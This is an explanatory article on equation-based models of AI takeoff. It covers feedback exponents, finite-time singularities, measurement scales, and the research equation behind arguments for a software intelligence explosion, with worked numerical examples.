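# Modelling AI takeoff with systems of equations: how feedback terms determine growth rates

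## What a takeoff model contains

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, while doing a growing part of the research that improves them. People who expect a takeoff disagree mostly about its speed. A takeoff model is an attempt to work out that speed with a small set of equations in which AI capability, research, computing power and economic output feed into one another. Solving the equations shows whether growth slows down, settles at a steady rate or keeps accelerating.

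The argument for a fast takeoff is much older than the equations. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this conclusion holds only if the process repeats, with each system building the next, a step Good left implicit.

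Repeated improvement does not guarantee an explosion, though. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100, in arbitrary units. If each successor is 50% better than its maker, ability runs 100, 150, 225, 338 and eventually passes any level. If the first successor adds 50 points, the next 25, the one after that 12.5, and so on, halving each time, every machine still designs a better one, but ability never reaches 200. Both sequences satisfy Good's premises. They differ in how hard the next improvement is to find, and his premises don't specify that or how long each round takes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion may not follow if returns diminish or if the feedback loop runs short of some other input it needs.

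### Stocks, flows, growth rates and elasticities

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and a flow is the amount added to it per unit of time. For example, a library's collection is a stock, and the books it buys each month are a flow. The main stocks in takeoff models are the software level, $A$, and compute, $K$. The software level is the efficiency of the algorithms, meaning how much AI work or capability a given amount of computing yields. Compute is the hardware available to run, train and experiment on AI systems. A dot over a letter marks the flow into that stock, so $\dot{A}$ is the improvement in software per unit of time.

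The growth rate of a stock is its flow divided by its present level, $g_A = \dot{A}/A$. Gaining 400 people in a year is 2% growth for a town of 20,000 but 0.2% for a city of 200,000. Cunningham and colleagues measure software progress by the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

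An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. Suppose a bakery takes on 1% more bakers, buys no new ovens, and turns out 0.6% more bread. The elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is then 0.6. In symbols, for an output Y and an input X,

$$\varepsilon_{Y,X} = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}.$$

If Y is simply X raised to a power, the elasticity is constant and equals the exponent. In that case the bakery would get $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5 times the bread, from twice the bakers. This is why so much of the argument about takeoff comes down to the exponents. (Real elasticities need not stay constant. A bakery with one oven and fifty bakers gets next to nothing from the fifty-first.)

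Models also differ in how they treat time. A differential equation gives the rate of change at every instant, so each gain starts to feed back at once. A difference equation gives the level at the next step based on the current level, so a gain made during a step doesn't feed back until the step ends. For example, at 100% annual interest, 1,000 euros grow to 2,000 in a year if the interest is credited once at the end, and to about 2,718 if it is credited continuously. Ord calls differential equations a logical choice for self-improving AI because they are the standard tool for feedback in physics, engineering and economics. However, AI systems arrive one after another, and training and testing a successor takes time.

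### What the modeller has to specify

Before a takeoff model yields any answer at all, its author has to make seven kinds of choice.

1. The stocks. Software alone is the minimum. A fuller model adds compute, data and the ordinary capital of the economy.
2. A law of motion for each stock, that is, an equation for the flow into it. For software this is a research equation, with researchers, experiments and the existing software level on the right-hand side.
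3. The exponents in those equations. They fix how much a doubling of each input is worth, and how quickly ideas get harder to find as software advances.
4. The tasks that AI performs. The automated share, f, is the fraction of tasks in a sector that AI does instead of people. The modeller must also decide how far plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work in the tasks that remain.
5. The inputs that grow from outside, which economists call exogenous. If the number of human researchers rises 10% a year because the author wrote that in, no feedback loop deserves the credit.
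6. Starting values: how good the software is today, how many chips there are, how much of the research AI already does.
7. Ceilings, if any. Some algorithms have an obvious one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, which nobody can ever improve by more than a factor of two.

A model with no AI in it shows how few lines this can take, and how much hangs on them. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, wanted to explain why the human population grew faster and faster over most of history. He has two quantities that grow, technology A and population p, and one that never does, land. Output is

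$$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}$$

once land, being constant, has the value one. The exponent α is below 1, so extra people on the same land each produce a little less. Kremer then assumes that population adjusts immediately to whatever number the available technology can keep at a fixed income per head. Better technology therefore means more people, not richer people. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, α is two thirds, and the elasticity of population with respect to technology is $1/(1-\alpha) = 3$: a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

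His other assumption closes the loop. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same however many people go on to use it, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Put the two assumptions together and the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself:

$$\dot{p}/p = c\,p,$$

where c is a constant. That is much faster than exponential growth, in which the left-hand side would not change at all.

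The data fit the simple version surprisingly well until about 1960. In Kremer's table, the world had 610 million people in 1700 and was growing by 0.33% a year. By 1950 it had 2,516 million and was growing by 1.8%. The population had multiplied by about four and its growth rate by about five and a half. Kremer also found that among societies cut off from one another, those that began with more people had faster technological change. But after 1960 the growth rate drifted down from 2.0% to 1.8% while the population kept climbing, and the simple version has no term that would produce this decline. Kremer's fuller version lets population lag behind technology, so that incomes rise, and lets population growth fall once people are rich enough. A term that had been too small to notice for thousands of years came to dominate within a few decades, which is a useful warning for anyone fitting curves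 to AI progress.

### Slowing, steady and accelerating growth

Any stock that keeps rising shows one of three broad types of long-run behaviour, however many stocks the model contains. The types differ in the stock's growth rate, not its level.

In a slowing model, the growth rate falls as the stock rises, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. For example, software that gains ten units every year will eventually pass any level, but its annual growth rate is 10% when the level is 100 and 1% when it is 1,000.

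Steady growth is exponential, with a constant growth rate and equal doubling times. If every outside input is constant, steady growth requires a feedback of exactly the right strength, so that a 1% higher software level brings exactly 1% more improvement per year. Cunningham and colleagues call this a knife-edge. Steady growth is much easier to get when outside inputs keep growing, because an ever larger research effort can offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements for decades. Their reading of the evidence is that this happened in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. A straight line on a logarithmic chart of past AI progress is therefore weak evidence of how strong the feedback is.

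In an accelerating model the growth rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Many equations of this type reach infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity, but Ord shows that some accelerate forever without doing so. He doubts that anyone working in the field literally expects a singularity to happen. Proponents claim that the curve could describe a large part of the growth better than an exponential would, until some limit takes effect.

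### From Solomonoff to the economists

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, combines two equations into a takeoff model. In the first, money spent on computers enlarges a research community that is partly human and partly artificial. In the second, the computing power that a dollar buys improves at a rate proportional to the size of that community. The solution reaches infinity within years, and Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations break down before then. Kremer's population model has the same kind of loop, with people in place of machines. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that rich economies in the twentieth century showed no sign of the faster growth that a larger research effort should have brought. In his own model, ideas get harder to find, and long-run growth depends on factors such as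 population growth. Ord notes that several recent models of self-improving AI start from Jones's equation.

Economists turned directly to AI with *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), which treats AI as the automation of both the production of goods and the search for new ideas. One of its themes is that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. The paper also returns to Good's claim. According to the summary in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a single parameter for the returns to accumulated capability determines whether growth fades away or diverges. Cunningham and colleagues consider Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework an early formal model of takeoff itself. The economics papers of 2026 build on this earlier work. In April, Davidson, Basil Halperin,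 Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a general theory of technologies that improve one another, which also includes feedback loops through economic output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) considers what the economy might look like if machines can do every task more cheaply than people. In September, Cunningham and colleagues published a paper mostly about which of the loops can be measured.

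### Automation, self-sustaining acceleration and explosion

AI improving AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the name has become nearly useless as a technical term because people use it to mean different things. Two of the September paper's nine co-authors list these meanings in a note published by METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI. Some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that develops its successors with no human help. The September paper therefore uses narrower terms.

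AI research is automatable when AI can make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Regulation or slow adoption could still keep people in their jobs. A growth path has self-sustaining acceleration if the growth rate of software would still rise with the software level, $A$, when every outside input, such as human labour and training compute, was held fixed. In elasticity terms, a 1% rise in $A$ must raise its rate of change, $\dot{A}$, by more than 1%, counting every route by which software helps to improve software. The outside inputs are held fixed because they are now growing very fast. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite put staff growth at the leading AI companies at two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, and some of today's progress would fade if hiring stopped.

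Fully automated research can speed up or slow down, depending on how fast ideas get harder to find. In a simple example, a company's AI systems do all of its research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of the software level lets the same chips do twice as much research work per month, and the current doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires four times as much work as the last, the next two will take 24 and 48 months. If each requires only one and a half times as much, they will take 9 months and just under 7. Bottlenecks can also slow fully automated research, for instance if the extra AI researchers all need to run experiments and the number of chips does not increase.

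Acceleration can also be self-sustaining while human researchers remain part of it, as long as it does not depend on their number continuing to grow.

An acceleration can also be real but temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up work on one part of the software until another part, which AI cannot help with, limits overall progress. They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that are useful for improving algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own, with little effect on the wider economy.

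In the paper, an intelligence explosion means that capability goes to infinity in finite time. This is a stronger condition than endless acceleration, because a growth rate can rise forever without capability reaching infinity by any particular date.

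## How a single feedback equation grows

The gap between endless acceleration and an explosion at a particular date already appears in the smallest takeoff model there is, with one stock and one equation:

$$\dot{A} = kA^m.$$

Here $A$ is the software level, or some other measure of what AI can do, and k is a positive constant that sets the pace. The feedback exponent, m, is the elasticity on which self-sustaining acceleration depends: when $A$ is 1% higher, it improves m% faster, counting every route. (Ord writes r for it, a letter that other papers use for something else.)

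### Solving the equation

The first step is to put everything that involves $A$ on one side and time on the other, which gives $A^{-m}\,dA = k\,dt$. Adding up both sides from the starting level $A_0$ gives, for any m other than 1,

$$\frac{A^{1-m} - A_0^{1-m}}{1-m} = kt.$$

The constant k is awkward to interpret, because its units change with m. The initial growth rate is easier to picture. It equals $g_0 = kA_0^{m-1}$, and substituting it for k gives

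$$A(t) = A_0\left[1 + (1-m)\,g_0 t\right]^{1/(1-m)}.$$

If $m$ is below 1, the bracket grows at a constant rate and $A$ grows like a power of time. Growth is linear when $m$ is 0, follows the square of time when $m$ is ½, and follows the fifth power when $m$ is 0.8. In each case the proportional growth rate falls towards zero.

The formula doesn't apply when $m = 1$, because it would divide by zero. In that case, the integral on the left is a logarithm, and the solution is the exponential $A_0e^{g_0t}$.

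If m is above 1, the bracket shrinks. Its exponent is now negative, so $A$ goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{(m-1)\,g_0}.$$

Doubling either the initial growth rate or the distance of m from 1 halves the wait. The formula also works from any later moment, with the growth rate at that moment in place of $g_0$.

For a worked example, let $A$ start at 1 and initially grow at ln 3, or about 1.1, a year. At that rate an exponential triples every year. Algorithmic efficiency has improved about that fast over the past decade, according to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, who also cite a newer estimate of six times a year. (Those gains came while staff and chips were multiplying too, so ln 3 is only an illustration of what feedback alone might do.) Three values of m then give these levels:

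| Years | m = 0.8 | m = 1 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |

After one year, the three runs are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. After four years, the largest is more than a thousand times the smallest. The run with m = 1.2 reaches its singularity after 1/(0.2 × 1.1), or about 4.55 years.

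Doubling times show why $A$ reaches infinity in finite time when m > 1. The growth rate is proportional to $A^{m-1}$, so each time $A$ doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of $2^{m-1}$ and the next doubling takes $2^{1-m}$ times as long as the last. For m = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. The first takes 7.1 months, the second 6.2 and the third 5.4, and the infinite series adds up to about 55 months, which is $t^*$. For m = 1, every doubling takes 7.6 months. For m = 0.8, the first takes 8.1 months and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before.

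The date of the singularity is very sensitive to how far m exceeds 1. With the same initial growth rate, the singularity arrives after 2.3 years if m = 1.4, 9.1 years if m = 1.1, and 910 years if m = 1.001. With m = 1.001, $A$ reaches 81.8 after four years, compared with 81 under plain exponential growth, so an exponent barely above 1 still leads to a singularity but makes little practical difference over that period.

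Real research won't follow a power law exactly, but an exact fit isn't necessary. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the equation as a lower bound on the rate of improvement. If ability always improves at least as fast as $kA^m$, with m above 1, it reaches infinity at $t^*$ or earlier. If it never improves faster than $kA$, for some fixed k, it doesn't reach infinity at any finite date.

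### A test for singularities

Among power laws, every curve that beats all exponentials also reaches infinity in finite time. Ord asked whether this is a fact about feedback or only about power laws. He replaces $kA^m$ with an arbitrary function:

$$\dot{A} = f(A).$$

At level $A$ the stock rises at speed f(A), so a small further rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives the date at which the stock reaches infinity:

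$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

There is a singularity if the integral converges to a finite total, and none if it diverges, however steep the curve looks. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. A second condition is that f(A) stays above zero all the way up, because a stock gets stuck at any level where its improvement falls to zero. For the power law with m above 1, the integral is $1/((m-1)g_0)$, which gives the same date as before.

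The interesting case is $f(A) = A\log A$. (Logarithms here are natural ones, and $A$ must start above 1 so that the logarithm is positive.) The growth rate, f(A)/A, is log A, which rises without limit, so this stock eventually overtakes every exponential. But the blow-up integral diverges. With u = log A it becomes the integral of 1/u, which is log u, and that has no upper limit. The solution is

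$$A(t) = A_0^{\,e^{t}},$$

an exponential of an exponential. Starting from 2, the stock passes 160 at time 2, a million at time 3 and $10^{16}$ at time 4, yet it has a finite value at every date.

The doubling times again show why. Starting from 2, the doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time, and the nth takes log((n+1)/n), or roughly 1/n for large n. These times shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite, since the first n doublings together take log(n+1), which grows without limit. In the example with m = 1.2, each doubling time was a fixed fraction of the last, so the sum was finite.

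Ord suggests how such an equation could arise. Suppose $A$ counts AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their number, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. Multiplying the two gives $A\log A$. He also found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had argued for this form in 2003, partly because it avoids the infinity. Still, the zone between exponential growth and singularities is narrow in equations of this kind. Multiplying by a further factor of log(log A) leaves the stock without a singularity, but squaring the logarithm in $A\log A$ is enough to create one. (The zone becomes much wider once each round of improvement takes time.)

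In the squared version, where the growth rate is $A(\log A)^2$, A reaches infinity in finite time along a curve that rises faster than any hyperbola. Genewein and colleagues write that only hyperbolic growth, the kind that power laws with m above 1 produce, leads to an actual singularity. This common simplification holds among power laws but not in general.

### Why a finite stretch of data cannot decide

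The blow-up integral runs to infinity, but data on f(A) stop at today's level of A, so they are compatible with either a finite or an infinite integral.

Over a limited range, an $A\log A$ curve and a power law can grow at almost the same rate. The elasticity of $A\log A$ with respect to $A$ is 1 + 1/log A, which is about 1.2 near $A$ = 148, where the logarithm is 5. If a power law with m = 1.2 has the same growth rate as the $A\log A$ curve at that point, the two rates differ by no more than about 2.5% between $A$ = 55 and $A$ = 400, a sevenfold range. If the shared growth rate at 148 is ln 3 a year, crossing that range takes a little under two years.

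Starting from 148, the power law reaches infinity in about 4.6 years. By then the other curve has risen about 5,400-fold but is still finite. Two years of noisy benchmark scores would not have been enough to tell the two curves apart.

Ord's simpler warning is that growth can keep speeding up without heading for a singularity. Suppose some measure of AI, $A$, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly rate keeps gaining ten percentage points, $A$ grows as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, which is finite at every date. On the power-law reading, the same acceleration would have to lead to a singularity.

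He concludes that an elasticity above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion, but limited evidence, because it also matters how the elasticity changes as $A$ rises. In a power law the elasticity is constant, whereas for $A\log A$ it falls towards 1. As $A$ rises from 55 to 400, it falls from 1.25 to 1.17, and measuring that change would take far better data than anyone has. The distinction may matter little in practice, since a 5,400-fold rise in under five years would be drastic enough, and either curve could stop holding long before then.

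### How the scale changes the curve

All of this assumes that $A$ is measured on a scale where percentage changes are meaningful. On some temperature scales, they may not be. When a room warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the Celsius reading doubles, but on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the temperature rises by 3.5%, from 283 to 293.

Chess is an example of the same problem in AI. Programmers usually report playing strength in Elo points, and chess programs have improved roughly linearly on that scale. Ord points out that an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 100 points every year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by a factor of 1.8 every year. Its progress is linear in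 Elo points but exponential in odds, and playing more games can't show which description is right.

Whether growth counts as "super-exponential" depends on the scale. If $B = \log A$, then $B$ rises at the rate $\dot{A}/A$, which is the growth rate of $A$. When $A$ grows exponentially, $B$ rises in a straight line. When $\dot{A} = A\log A$, $A$ grows super-exponentially but $B$ grows only exponentially. If $\dot{A}$ follows a power law in $A$ with exponent $m > 1$, however, $B$ still goes to infinity at the same time $t^*$ as $A$, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

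Scales can also differ by a power, so that B = $A^c$ with c positive. The growth rate of B is then c times that of $A$, and B's feedback exponent is 1 + (m − 1)/c. For example, squaring the scale lowers m from 1.2 to 1.1 and doubles the initial growth rate. The two changes cancel in the formula for $t^*$, so the date stays the same. An estimate of m therefore can't be interpreted unless its scale is stated, and it is a mistake to compare estimates made on different scales.

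Ord calls two measures similar if either one growing without limit implies that the other does too. Switching between similar measures therefore preserves a singularity, but many measures are not similar. Unlimited computing efficiency would solve many problems, but Ord doubts that it would solve all of them, since much recent progress has depended on training tasks whose answers a computer can check. Efficiency could then grow without limit while a broader measure of ability levelled out. The conversion between measures is just as uncertain before any limit is reached. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that effective compute, which combines more hardware, better hardware and better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. Capability then rises by one step a year if each equal step needs ten times as much effective compute, but tenfold a year if capability is proportional to effective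 compute.

A singularity can even be an artefact of the scale. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. If an AI system fails on 10% of its tasks and its failure rate falls by two percentage points every year, it fails once in 10 tasks at the start, once in 12.5 after a year, then once in 16.7, 25 and 50, and not at all after five years. The number of tasks per failure follows the feedback equation exactly, with m = 2 and an initial growth rate of 20% a year. It reaches infinity on the date that the formula for $t^*$ gives, although all that changes in the final year is that the system gets the last 2% of its tasks right. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that disappears when one measures the same thing differently.

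Ord applies the point to METR's time horizon, which rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, measured by how long they take people. The measure has grown at least exponentially in recent years. He argues that an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, and that the system could still lack abilities the benchmark doesn't test, such as learning continually or from few examples. He also doubts that such a measure could drive its own growth to infinity, because it describes how long a system can work without error rather than how fast it works.

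Jafari and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity by fixing one scale in advance. They start from an AI system's losses, or error scores, on a set of benchmark tasks. One unit of capability is a fixed proportional cut in the average ratio of these losses to their lowest possible values. That ratio can't fall below one, so the scale has a maximum, which a system reaches when every loss is at its lowest possible value. Capability on this scale can therefore never go to infinity, whatever the feedback. Fixing a scale makes estimates comparable, but the choice of scale may also unintentionally settle whether the model allows a singularity.

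### Optimisation power, recalcitrance and the early toy models

The best-known informal version of the feedback equation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He sets the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equal to the effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimisation power, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance:

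$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}.$$

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) works through two cases. In both, part of the effort to improve the system comes from outside, and the rest comes from the system itself in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially (m = 1). If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, for instance because the system finds the easy improvements first, the rising effort and rising recalcitrance cancel in the long run and growth becomes linear (m = 0). Benthall is right that this doesn't prove an explosion is impossible, but it does show that claims about the speed of takeoff depend mostly on what they assume about recalcitrance.

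Bostrom's faster scenario needs recalcitrance (R) to fall. *Modelling Continuous Progress*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the reasoning. If computing power has grown exponentially under roughly constant effort (O), recalcitrance must have fallen in inverse proportion to the computing power already reached. Once the system's own intelligence (I) supplies most of the effort, O is proportional to I and R to 1/I, so the rate of improvement, O/R, is proportional to $I^2$, which is the feedback equation with m = 2.

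The post sets this beside an equation that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed in 2008. He imagined chip engineers who run on the chips they design. If y is the working time that these engineers have experienced, and chip speed is exponential in it, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^y.$$

This model also has m = 2, even though it looks far more extreme than Bostrom's. Its chip speed $s = e^y$ obeys $\dot{s} = s^2$. If speed doubles with every 18 months of experienced time, as Yudkowsky assumed, the singularity comes about 2.2 years after the engineers move onto the chips.

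Both arguments for m = 2 rely on the weak premise that past effort was constant. Ord notes that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement has taken ever more labour and capital. If that effort had grown as fast as computing power, the same exponential record would imply constant recalcitrance and an exponent of 1, with no singularity.

The LessWrong post mainly examines a different feature of these models, the sudden switch from human effort to self-improvement, and replaces it with a gradual S-shaped curve. The curve sets how much of a system's intelligence can go into improving itself. In the post's simulations, a gentler switch makes growth pick up earlier and more smoothly. With one choice of settings, and a starting doubling time of 23 years to match the world economy, successive doublings take 9 years, 4 years and about 1 year, compared with 23 years, 23 years and about 1 year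 for an abrupt switch. The author calls the step to the real economy "irresponsible", and these were only the second settings tried, so the numbers are not a forecast. The simulations do show that two models can end in equally fast growth but give very different amounts of warning.

None of these models defines the scale of intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review (2018)* lists the lack of a clear measure among the researcher Toby Walsh's 2016 counterarguments to a singularity, and Benthall complains that Bostrom gives no units for his three quantities. A change of units, such as from metres to feet, would only change the constant k, but switching from I to log I changes the shape of the equation. Intelligence on the new scale improves at the rate O/(RI), so its recalcitrance is R multiplied by I. Someone who holds that recalcitrance is constant and someone who holds that it rises with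 intelligence may therefore expect the same future and differ only in the scale they use to measure intelligence.

Recent economic models mostly avoid the problem by letting $A$ stand for the efficiency of software. This gives a doubling of $A$ a definite meaning, since the same work then needs half the chips. Ord observes that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but leaves out any gain from AI systems becoming more intelligent.

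## The research equation and the software-only loop

So far the feedback exponent, m, has been a number that the modeller picks. Models that start from the 1995 research equation of Jones derive it instead. The equation is

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of the technology they work on (software), and δ is a constant for the productivity of a single researcher. Whether growth slows down or speeds up depends on the exponents λ and β.

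### What the exponents mean for researchers

Suppose a lab doubles its staff overnight. Research goes twice as fast if λ is 1, but only $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4, times as fast if λ is 0.5, because some of the new people duplicate others' work and everyone spends more time coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. It applies only to work that people do at the same time. With λ at 0.5, ten people working for one month achieve about as much as one person working for three months.

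The other exponent is easier to read after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate:

$$g_A = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

If β were 0, a team of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's percentage gains halve each time the software level doubles, because the easy improvements have gone. This is the fishing-out effect. Computer chips are a well-known example. According to Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year for decades, but by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. (Some papers write φ for 1 − β. When φ is positive, past discoveries make the next absolute gain easier, and when it is negative they make it harder.)

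The ratio r = λ/β combines the two effects. For software to grow at the same percentage rate after its level has doubled, $L^{\lambda}$ must rise by a factor of $2^{\beta}$, so the number of researchers must rise by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. That means four times as many researchers if r is 0.5, twice as many if r is 1, and about 1.4 times as many if r is 2.

### Why human research needs a growing workforce

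Suppose the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. Then $L^{\lambda}$ grows at the rate λn, while $A^{-\beta}$ shrinks at the rate $\beta g_A$. The growth rate of software stays constant only if these two cancel, which requires

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda n}{\beta} = rn.$$

With r = 1.3 and 10% more researchers every year, software growth settles at rn = 13% a year, regardless of where it starts. If software is growing faster than that, improvements get harder to find more quickly than the workforce expands, and growth slows back to 13%. If software is growing more slowly, the workforce expands faster than the difficulty rises, and growth speeds up.

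However, an economy can grow faster than its long-run rate for most of a century before it settles down. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US economic growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, a better allocation of people and resources, and a rising share of people in research, none of which can continue forever.

If the workforce stops growing, n is 0 and so is the long-run growth rate. With L constant, Jones's equation becomes the single feedback equation with m = 1 − β, and its solution gives

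$$g_A(t) = \frac{g_0}{1+\beta g_0 t}.$$

With β = 1 and an initial growth rate of 50% a year, growth falls to 25% after two years, 12.5% after six and about 6% after fourteen, so each doubling of the software level takes twice as long as the one before. In the long run the growth rate is close to 1/(βt), which doesn't depend on the size of the team. A larger team gets further, but its growth fades in the same way. If the workforce shrinks, the software level has a ceiling. In the same example, with λ = 1 and the number of researchers falling by 10% a year, software never gets beyond six times its starting level.

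Better researchers could in principle make up for a lack of growth in the number of researchers, but Jones doubts that education can do this indefinitely. If a year of schooling makes someone 5% more productive and every researcher gets 20 years of it, the workforce becomes more productive by a constant factor but doesn't keep improving.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

AI labour is different because research can increase it directly. Doubling $A$ lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of AI labour is compute times the software level:

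$$L = KA.$$

Ord points out that Solomonoff's 1985 model made the same move for computer hardware. Putting KA in place of L in Jones's equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta (KA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta K^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

If compute is fixed, $\delta K^{\lambda}$ is a constant, and the software-only loop is the single feedback equation with

$$m = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

The λ term appears because better software supplies more AI researchers, and the −β term because improvements get harder to find. The exponent m exceeds 1 when λ > β, or equivalently when r > 1.

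This condition doesn't depend on the stock of chips. A company with twice as many chips starts with a growth rate $2^{\lambda}$ times as high, but its progress still slows down if r is below 1.

### Doublings of input and output

The condition r > 1 also has an intuitive explanation, which starts from the total amount of research done so far. Jones's equation has an exact solution for any history of research effort:

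$$A^{\beta} = A_0^{\beta} + \beta\delta E,$$

where E is cumulative effective research, meaning $L^{\lambda}$ added up over time. If E covers the whole history of the field, the starting level is negligible and $A$ is proportional to $E^{1/\beta}$.

Suppose E doubles. Software then doubles 1/β times. With the number of chips fixed, AI labour also doubles 1/β times, and each of these doublings makes research $2^{\lambda}$ times as fast. Research therefore becomes $2^{\lambda/\beta}$, or $2^r$, times as fast. The next doubling of E takes twice as much research as the last, so it takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long. If r is 1, each doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, the extra AI labour more than makes up for the extra work, and each doubling is quicker than the one before.

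Cumulative research, E, therefore follows its own feedback equation, with exponent r. The exponent for software, $A$, is 1 + λ − β. The two exponents differ because E is a power of $A$, but they are always on the same side of 1.

The same reasoning applies to any process whose output becomes its input. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives an example in which 200 units of input produce 20 units of output. Two of those 20 units are added to the input, which grows by 1%. Suppose the input has doubled to 400 and a tenth of the output is still added to it. If output has also doubled, to 40, the input again grows by 1%. If output has quadrupled, to 80, the input grows by 2%.

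In practice, researchers usually define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, without adjusting for duplicated effort. This equals λ/β if λ is 1 or if the number of researchers has been growing exponentially for a long time. In the second case, the equality holds because cumulative researcher-years grow at rate n while software grows at rate rn.

### Two worked cases

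At two hypothetical companies, AI systems do all of the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Both have λ = 0.91, chosen to give round values of r. The first company has β = 1.3, so r = 0.7 and m = 0.61. The second has β = 0.7, so r = 1.3 and m = 1.21. The first doubling of software takes six months at both companies.

Each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce, which makes research $2^{0.91}$, or 1.88, times as fast. But each doubling requires $2^{\beta}$ times as much research as the one before, which is 2.46 times as much at the first company and 1.62 times as much at the second.

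| Doubling | Research speed | Work needed, r = 0.7 | Months, r = 0.7 | Work needed, r = 1.3 | Months, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 6.0 | 1 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 1.9 | 2.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 3rd | 3.5 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 4th | 6.6 | 14.9 | 13.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 5th | 12.5 | 36.8 | 17.7 | 7.0 | 3.4 |

Speed and work are relative to the first doubling, with speed measured at the start of each doubling. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 31% longer than the last, and the first five take more than four and a half years. With r = 1.3, each takes 14% less time than the last, the first five take just under two years, and infinitely many would take about 44 months in total. After 44 months, software at the company with r = 0.7 has improved about 21-fold.

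The value of r alone doesn't determine how quickly growth accelerates. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.23, r is still 1.3, but m is only 1.07. With the same six-month start, the singularity comes after nearly 11 years instead of less than four. The distance of m from 1 is

$$m - 1 = \lambda\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right),$$

so heavy duplication of effort brings both slowing and accelerating paths closer to a plain exponential.

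### The argument for a software intelligence explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use this loop to argue that AI progress could keep accelerating without new chips. They start at the point where AI can do every task in AI research and development, and hold hardware constant from then on. They also assume that AI companies keep pursuing their short-term interests and that nobody deliberately slows the process down.

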